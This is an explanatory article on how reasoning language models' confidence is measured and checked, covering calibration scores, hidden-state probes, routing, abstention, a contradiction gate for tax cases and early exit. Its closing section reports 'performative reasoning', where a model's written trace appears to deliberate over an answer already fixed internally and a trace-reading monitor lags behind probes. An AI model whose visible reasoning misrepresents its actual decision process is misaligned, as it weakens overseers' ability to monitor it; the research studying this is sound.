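# When AI Models Check Their Reasoning and Estimate Their Confidence

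## What is being checked, and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a mistake anywhere in it can make the answer wrong.

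Benchmarks measure how often a model is right overall, but not whether a particular answer is right. Researchers have tried to estimate that by asking models to state their confidence as a number, sampling several answers to the same question, and reading the model's internal state. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, that model is much more useful, because low confidence warns users that an answer may be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, so the measurements have to come from research papers.

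### The moments of a response

Most current reasoning models learn their habits through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each training question, the model produces several complete responses, called rollouts, and an automatic checker scores each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses that scored 1 more probable.

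Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model this way with 16 rollouts per question. They rewarded only the correctness of the final answer and the use of a fixed format, reasoning first and answer second. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, yet its traces came to contain reflection, passages where it goes back over what it has already written, often after the word "wait". The reward has a blind spot, though. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it pays the same for a lucky guess as for a sound derivation, so nothing in it discourages overconfidence. (Later work adds a reward for calibration, which has its own section below.)

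One response gives three kinds of occasion for a check, and they differ in how much there is to go on.

When the model has read the question and written nothing, there is only the question, together with the hidden states (vectors of numbers) that the model computed while reading it. An estimate made here is pre-reasoning confidence:

P(correct | question)

While the reasoning is under way there is also a partial trace, and a new estimate is possible after every token. This is mid-reasoning confidence, P(correct | question, partial trace). Once the answer is on the page, a judge has everything, and the estimate becomes post-answer confidence:

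P(correct | question, trace, answer)

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence before reasoning and confidence after answering are different quantities, rather than one quantity measured at two times. Suppose a model solves a question in six rollouts out of ten. Before any reasoning, the right confidence is 0.6 for all ten, since nothing yet distinguishes them. Once the answers exist, a perfect judge would give 1 to the six correct ones and 0 to the other four. The earlier number depends only on the model and the question, while the later one also depends on the particular rollout.

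The pre-reasoning probability must equal the average of the post-answer probabilities over all the responses the model might produce, and the same holds at every point in between. So if a model's confidence rises on average while it reasons, across all its attempts at the same questions, then its confidence was too low at the start or is too high at the end.

A finished answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense its probability of being correct is already 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues say in a footnote that the remaining uncertainty belongs to a judge with limited information or computation.

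The confidence estimate at each moment also informs a different decision, since an estimate made after 20,000 tokens of reasoning can't help decide whether to generate them. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) pairs confidence before the trace with estimating how hard a problem is, confidence during the trace with stopping attempts that look unpromising, and confidence after the trace with choosing among finished answers.

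### Verdicts and probabilities

Verification produces a verdict. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) uses the usual formal definition of a verifier, a function that takes a question and an output and returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier may be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, another trained model, or a program that compares the answer with an answer key. In self-verification, the model that produced the output also judges it. A verdict can also apply to a single step, or to the question itself, which may be contradictory.

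Verifiers make mistakes, including the automatic ones that RLVR relies on. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one mathematics training set in which over 38% of the responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Such errors matter for everything below because confidence experiments nearly always count an answer as correct when a checker marks it correct.

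Confidence is a probability, and it turns into a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive where the threshold should lie. Let G be what the user gains by trusting a correct answer instead of rejecting it, and L what the user saves by rejecting a wrong answer instead of trusting it. Then the user should trust an answer when

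confidence > L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the answer is worth using only when confidence is above 0.9. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A confidence of 0.75 can therefore be high enough for a reading list but too low for a stock trade. The verdict "right" isn't enough to make this decision, because the confidence behind it could be 60% or 99%.

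### Four sources of confidence

The oldest source is the model's own token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = ∏ₜ P(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

The product of token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root for an answer of T tokens, or just average the token probabilities. This signal takes almost no extra compute, but it is less useful in reasoning models. The trace has usually reached an answer before the model starts its answer line, and the model then copies that answer with near certainty whether or not it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the answer-token distribution in reasoning models as heavily saturated, with the uncertainty spread along the trace. Li and colleagues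 therefore measure confidence along the trace. At each position, they take the k most probable next tokens and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities. When one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities and the score is high. The score is not limited to the range from 0 to 1, so it can rank traces but does not directly measure how often they are right.

Stated confidence is the number, such as "80%", that a model writes when asked how confident it is. Getting this number requires no access to the model's internals, and it is usually the only kind of confidence a user sees. In its summary of earlier work, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that these numbers tend to be too high.

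A third method asks the same question K times and counts agreement. If the most common answer appears in m of the K responses, the confidence is m / K. A model that understands a question well should answer it consistently, but a model can also make the same mistake every time, which produces high agreement on a wrong answer. Agreement is also coarse (with two samples the only possible values are 0.5 and 1) and takes a lot of compute, because every sample from a reasoning model is another full trace. The method doesn't fit neatly into the scheme of moments, because it needs finished answers but scores the question rather than any one trace. Two responses that reach the same answer, one by good reasoning and the other by bad, get the same number.

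Finally there are probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a probability of correctness. In the common linear version, which Kale (2026) uses in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the formula is

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe can read the model at any token, before, during or after the reasoning. The price is a set of marked examples and access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface generally don't provide.

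### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

Confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its values match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. Formally, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Confidence discriminates if right answers get higher values than wrong ones. Neither property brings the other with it.

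Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. Since a finite experiment rarely has many answers at exactly 0.83, the calculation sorts answers into groups (bins) by confidence, often ten of equal width. It then compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence and averages the gaps, weighting by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. Zero is best. The result depends on how many groups one chooses, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify this choice.

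The Brier score needs no groups. With pᵢ the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not,

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. A line of algebra shows why. If an answer is correct with probability r and the estimator reports q, the expected penalty is

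r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The term (q − r)² penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q = r. The other term is smallest when r is near 0 or 1, so an estimator also improves its score by sorting answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the correct one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

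AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means the confidence scores perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but whose AUROC is still 1.

### A worked example

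A model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. Estimator A assigns each answer a confidence of 0.8. Estimator B assigns 0.9 to 80 answers, of which 76 are correct, and 0.3 to the other 20, of which 4 are correct.

A has a single group, with mean confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is 0. B is a little off in both groups. Where it gives 0.9 the accuracy is 0.95, and where it gives 0.3 the accuracy is 0.2, so

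ECE of B = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

For the Brier score, A pays 0.04 on each of 80 correct answers and 0.64 on each of 20 wrong ones, an average of 0.16. B's penalties are

(76 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.49 + 16 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.074

AUROC compares each of the 80 correct answers with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs, and counts a tie as half. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs, and 368 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875.

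| Estimator | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B, 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.074 | 0.875 |

A has the better ECE, but its confidence scores don't help find the 20 errors, because a threshold below 0.8 accepts all 100 answers and a threshold of 0.8 or more rejects them all. With B, rejecting every answer with a confidence under 0.5 removes 20 answers, 16 of them wrong, and leaves 80 answers, 95% of them correct. B's calibration error is also easy to fix. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.95 and 0.3 as 0.2 lowers its ECE to 0 without changing its AUROC. Methods such as temperature scaling make this kind of adjustment after training. Relabelling can't help A separate right answers from wrong ones, because A gives them all the same confidence.

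Some real models behave much like A but lack its good calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, stated a confidence near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the hidden states contained information that was missing from the stated confidences.

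Which real method is best can also depend on the score used. Damani and colleagues trained a model with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and they obtained confidence estimates for its answers from several sources. The last two rows below, added for comparison, show calculated scores for constant estimators at that accuracy.

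| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Always 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.63 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The probe does far better than the token probabilities on ECE but far worse on AUROC. The token probabilities are therefore a better starting point for catching errors, although they are badly scaled. Always reporting a confidence of 0.63 does slightly better than the probe on the Brier score (0.23 against 0.24) and clearly better on ECE (0 against 0.10). The stated confidence gets the same scores, to two decimals, as an estimator that is certain every time.

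This probe read only the final layer, and other probes do better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated confidence. The two rank forecasts about equally well (AUROC of 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

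Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement between its sampled answers can work better than refining either signal alone. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. On mathematics, with two samples per question, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.73 and agreement had 0.71. Averaging the two signals raised it to 0.84, higher than either signal alone reached with eight samples (0.81 and 0.79). They chose AUROC, which measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, because stated confidence is often badly scaled and agreement is coarse. A user who needs 0.84 confidence to mean 84% correct would still have to check calibration separately.

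## Before reasoning begins: predicting success and checking the question

A model processes the question before it writes its first token. A probe can use the resulting hidden states to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. This is also the time to check whether the question has a correct answer.

### The probability that "I know"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know". It defines "knowing" by how often the model is right: P(IK) is the probability that the model answers a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one.

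"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" gave its models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, an extra output that reads the last token of the question, and trained it on 30 sampled answers per question. The output estimates P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. After training on trivia alone, it could still separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, though the training questions had neither.

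Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that the output might reflect how hard a question is for anyone rather than whether this particular model can answer it, a concern that also applies to all the later work. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the estimate was at least partly specific to the model.

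### A question-only probe, step by step

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built about the simplest probe possible and tried it on six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The recipe is:

1. Run the model on a question and save the hidden state at the question's final token. That state can draw on every earlier token, so it can reflect the whole question.
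2. Let the model answer at temperature 0, compare the answer with the reference, and label the question 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).
3. Average the hidden states of all the questions labelled 1, giving μ₁, and of all those labelled 0, giving μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction that points from failure towards success.
4. Score a new question with hidden state h by how far it lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

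score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

They repeated this at every second or fourth layer on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and kept the best layer for each model. Early layers did badly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The probe worked reasonably well with only 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match its performance with the full training set of more than 48,000.

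The score can rank questions, but it is not a probability until someone converts it.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models for the probe and two baselines. The first baseline is stated confidence, a percentage that each model wrote when asked whether it could answer the question. The second is a text-only predictor, trained on the same labels as the probe, which uses a separate model's numerical summary of the question. The probe and the text-only predictor were trained only on TriviaQA, so the other rows test how well they transfer.

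| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

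The text-only predictor beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models but lost most of its advantage on new subjects. This is a good sign for the probe, because a method that had learned only which trivia topics are hard should have declined in the same way. Outside GSM8K, the probe also ranked questions better than stated confidence did in 29 of 30 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835.

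### Does it work for mathematics?

None of the methods predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions in the hidden states. But the three example answers in their prompt each contained only a boxed number, so the models had to solve the problems without written working, and they got between 10.7% and 44.3% right. The poor predictions are therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

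The hidden states still contained some signal. A direction fitted on GSM8K classified questions with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for the trivia direction.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) let Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B write up to 512 tokens of working on olympiad problems, Chinese school exercises and algebra questions. They balanced each set so that half the responses were correct. A small neural network that read the last token of the prompt predicted whether a response would be correct with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

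This result is less impressive when compared with that of BERT, an older language model that classified the text of the prompt. BERT reached 53.5% to 69.1%, and the probe's lead over it ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. So on most of these sets, the wording of the question is enough to predict much of what the probe can predict.

Reading the hidden states later in the response didn't always improve the prediction. For Llama on the olympiad problems, the prediction was 76.4% accurate before the first token and 75.9% accurate at the end of the trace. When Afzal and colleagues interrupted the model halfway through 100 olympiad traces and made it answer, only 28 answers matched the ones it gave when left to finish, so the early prediction's accuracy doesn't mean that the model had the answer from the start.

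### What happens when the model reasons at length

Traces of 512 tokens are short by current standards. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The researchers' linear probe reads one of the fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. They fit the probe by logistic regression, then use held-out questions to rescale its output into a probability.

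They also tested the worry in Kadavath's footnote, using about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, that have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes recovered these human ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64, so general difficulty is easier to read from the hidden states. Still, the probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every effort setting.

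The most important finding for reasoning models is that linear probes detect the signal less well as reasoning effort increases. Averaged over three mathematics sets, the linear probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that the signal is still present, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully extract.

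The results for each question set make that hard to accept. All figures are AUROCs for predicting whether the most common of five answers is correct, and the last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Questions | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | Nonlinear, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
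| Average of all three | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Average without AIME 2025 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and at high effort the model got two of them wrong. The AUROC in that row is computed from 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, yet it counts for a third of the average. Without that row, the linear probe drops only from 0.81 to 0.77 and the nonlinear probe does worse than the linear one, so the apparent recovery comes from the model's two wrong answers.

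Some of the weakening seems to be real. On the AMC problems, with 2,975 test questions, the linear probe's score fell from 0.793 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort. The score of a predictor based only on word frequencies also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625. The failures that remain at high effort may depend less on the question. If so, no probe applied before reasoning begins could recover all of the loss.

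### One score for every answer

Even a perfect question-only estimate gives every answer to a question the same number, as in the earlier example of ten rollouts, so it can't be used to identify the one attempt in which the model drops a minus sign. Every comparison between answers to a single question is a tie, so the AUROC for those answers is exactly 0.5.

The size of this effect depends on how the success rates are spread. When the confidence equals the model's true success rate r, the expected Brier score is still r(1 − r), which is 0.09 at r = 0.9 and 0.25 at r = 0.5. If half the questions have r = 0.9 and the other half r = 0.5, an estimator that knows these rates exactly has an average Brier score of 0.17. Its AUROC over all the answers is only about 0.74, because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.74 on these questions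 would therefore have no room to improve on that measure.

A question-only probe can't help someone who samples ten solutions to a question and wants the best one. Most published figures don't show this limit. Moreno Cencerrado and Afzal both used temperature 0, which gives one answer per question, so their scores measure only how well a probe ranks questions.

To catch the dropped minus sign, a model needs information from the attempt itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. It reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning carry a signal that differs between two answers to the same question.

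### Routing, abstaining and setting a budget

Some decisions concern the question as a whole, and for these a single score per question is enough. One is routing, which means choosing the model that will answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a separate probe for each candidate model i and send the question to the one with the highest value of

pᵢ − λ · cᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated probability of success, cᵢ is the model's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.2, a small model with cost 0.05 and a large one with cost 1. If the probes give them 0.85 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.84 to 0.75. If the small model's probability is only 0.4, the large one wins.

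The candidate models were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings, so the router also sets a reasoning budget. On MATH, the router got 92.1% of questions right for $12.56. Using high effort for every question got 92.0% for $40.00, which is the basis for the paper's claim of savings of up to 70%. But using medium effort for every question got 91.4% for $11.78. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from not using high effort by default, and the probes add 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

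The router helped more on AIME 2025, where medium effort got only 83.3%. It matched high effort's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, but the test had just 30 questions. The two results also use different values of λ (0.10 and 0.04), and a router in practical use would need one value chosen in advance.

Setting a reasoning budget requires an estimate of the probability of success at each effort setting, because a low probability alone doesn't justify more reasoning. If the probability is 0.1 at low effort and 0.8 at high effort, the extra tokens are well worth using. If it is 0.1 at both, they are probably wasted.

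The other use is abstaining, which means declining a question or passing it to a person when the estimate is too low. Some of the models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally wrote "I don't know" without being told they could. Those questions were at the far negative end of the probe's direction, lower than the questions the models attempted and got wrong.

Abstaining requires a threshold, and thresholds transfer much less well than rankings do. For Ministral 8B, the trivia-trained probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.840. With a threshold that also came from trivia, its accuracy as a classifier on those questions was 0.500, against 0.774 for a direction and threshold fitted on city questions. Anyone who moves such a probe to a new subject needs some marked examples from that subject to set the threshold again. (A model can also learn to state its pre-reasoning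 confidence itself, which a later section covers.)

### Checking the question itself

All of these probes learned from questions with a reference answer. Real questions can lack one because a necessary fact is missing or two stated facts conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, studied this with 91 cases in US tax law. They made 78 defective versions by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as a taxpayer's income, and 108 more by adding a sentence that contradicts a stated fact. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in 2017.

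Six models had to return the tax owed, or a null value if the facts did not determine it. Four got 89% to 97% of the original cases right. When a number was missing, these four almost never gave the original answer. When an extra sentence made the facts conflict, they abstained at most 15% of the time and returned the original answer in 63% to 76% of cases. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number blocks the calculation, while a contradiction leaves the model with a usable value at every step.

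In a separate call, they then gave the same models the same cases and asked them only to label the facts as sufficient and consistent, incomplete, or contradictory, without calculating anything. The four accurate models now flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had earlier calculated a tax of $6,621 for Alice, identified the conflict between joint and separate filing.

This allows a simple safeguard, which they call a contradiction gate. The system runs both calls and replaces the answer with an abstention whenever the check returns "contradiction". In the table below, false alarms are clean cases that the check wrongly flagged as contradictory, and the last column shows by how many percentage points the gate lowers accuracy on clean cases.

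| Model | Abstains on contradictions, solving only | Abstains with the gate | False alarms | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 4.4% | 0.0 |

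The last two models answered without step-by-step reasoning and got 29.7% and 17.9% of the clean cases right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy, partly because it had already gotten the falsely flagged cases wrong.

Contradictions may be much rarer in practice than in this test, in which case even a false-alarm rate of 5.5% could make most flags false. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a contradiction. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the gate would flag about 8 of those 10 and 54 of the 990 sound cases, so about seven in eight flags would be false. At Qwen3.7-Plus's rates, about half the flags would be false.

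The gate works only because it ignores the "missing" label. Across the six models, the check gave that label to 80% of the clean cases, usually citing details that a strict reader could demand, such as the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions. A gate that also acted on this label would reject most of the clean cases.

Solving the case again is a poor substitute for the check. Sadowski and Chudziak ran each solver three times and counted any disagreement between the runs as a warning. For the accurate models, this caught 11% to 35% of the contradictions, with more false alarms than the gate. However, four of the six models ran at temperature 0, where answers can vary little between runs, so sampling at a higher temperature might work better.

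Detection also depends on how obvious the contradiction is. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts between joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of the cases in which a taxpayer has a child but no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only after meeting tests of age, residence and support, so a taxpayer can legally have a child and no dependents. The models may therefore have been right not to flag some of these cases.

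## During reasoning: signs of correctness in the model's hidden states

A reasoning trace usually contains more than one answer. The model reaches a result, writes "wait", tries another method, and gets the same result or a different one. Each intermediate answer is right or wrong, which gives a probe a target to predict long before the trace ends. Unlike a score based only on the question, the probe's prediction can differ between two attempts at the same question because it draws on the attempt itself.

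### A probe for intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built such a probe for six open reasoning models. Five of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The sixth, QwQ-32B, had learned through reinforcement learning. The procedure has five steps:

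1. Let the model answer a question, and split its trace into paragraphs.
2. Start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm".
3. Give the chunks and the reference answer to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracts the intermediate answer from each chunk and labels it right or wrong. Merge any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
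4. Save the last-layer hidden state at the final token of each chunk.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the label from that hidden state.

The classifier could be either a linear probe or a network with one small hidden layer. For each combination of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest of the ten best classifiers, which was a linear probe in 15 of the 24 combinations.

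The researchers report AUROCs above 0.7 when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, although their results include a 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was above 0.9 on AIME, but that test covers only 104 intermediate answers from 25 of the 30 problems. The researchers discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which probably removed some of the hardest problems.

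ECE was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations and never above 0.14. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe had an ECE of 0.03 but classified almost every answer as correct, much like estimator A in the earlier worked example.

The next table shows how well the probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model transfer between datasets. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
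|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic, partly because the signal on logic questions is weak. Even a probe trained on logic questions reaches only 0.67 on them. That probe ranks mathematical answers fairly well but gives badly scaled probabilities.

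All three transferred probes are also poorly calibrated on AIME. For the two trained on mathematics, a likely reason is that this model's intermediate answers were right less often on AIME (35%) than on GSM8K (71%) or MATH (77%). As with question-only probes, a change of subject degrades the probabilities more than the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning traces, and that probe did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's. They suggest that training a model on long traces strengthens the signal of correctness in its hidden states. However, the reasoning model's probe learned from 6,259 labelled chunks and the Instruct model's probe from at most 1,000 responses, so some of the gap could come from the amount of data.

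### Predicting an answer before it appears

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hidden states indicate that an answer will be correct before the model reaches it. They took the hidden state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk and labelled it by whether the chunk's eventual answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at its best.

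About 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the training data were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. An accuracy of 65% is therefore not evidence that the hidden states carry a signal of correctness. The AUROC is evidence of some signal, because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers and it also rose as the model approached its answer.

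Even when a probe is applied "before the answer", the model may already have written that answer earlier in the trace. The test traces contain about seven chunks each, and later chunks can repeat or re-check an earlier result. A probe at the start of the fifth chunk may therefore be detecting an answer from the first. A cleaner test would use only the first chunk of each trace.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

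A good probe can save tokens through early exit, which means stopping the reasoning before the model would stop on its own. After each intermediate answer, the system computes the probe's confidence, and it stops at the first answer whose confidence is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85 and the confidences are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, the system returns the third answer and skips the remaining reasoning.

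Zhang and colleagues tested this only with the same Llama model on the MATH dataset. Without early exit, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens, while a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems in 500. With the same token budget, the model got about 82.5% right when it stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers and 87.4% when the probe decided when to stop.

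The savings are somewhat idealized. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to traces that the model had already finished, so they don't count the cost of running the probe or of noticing in real time that a chunk has ended. They also read the thresholds off the test results instead of fixing one beforehand. (A later section compares other stopping rules.)

### Reading the answer the model will give

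These models were from early 2025, and most were distilled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Its probe also differs from the earlier ones because it predicts which of four options the model will finally choose, whether or not that option is correct.

They used three methods to predict the final choice from an unfinished trace:

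- An attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with weights learned in training, and classifies the result. An ordinary linear probe sees only one token.
- Forced answering, which cuts the trace off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the partial trace and names the option that the model seems to have settled on, or answers "N/A".

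For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the attention probe predicted the model's final answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A linear probe was correct 32% of the time, and a control probe trained on random labels 28%. The trace's hidden states therefore contain information about the final answer, but the hidden state of a single token doesn't reliably contain it.

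On these questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, and the monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the text reads like an attempt to work out an answer that is already available inside the model. In one case, the probe assigned over 90% probability to one meaning of "New World Order" before the reasoning began, and its confidence never changed as the model went through all four options three times.

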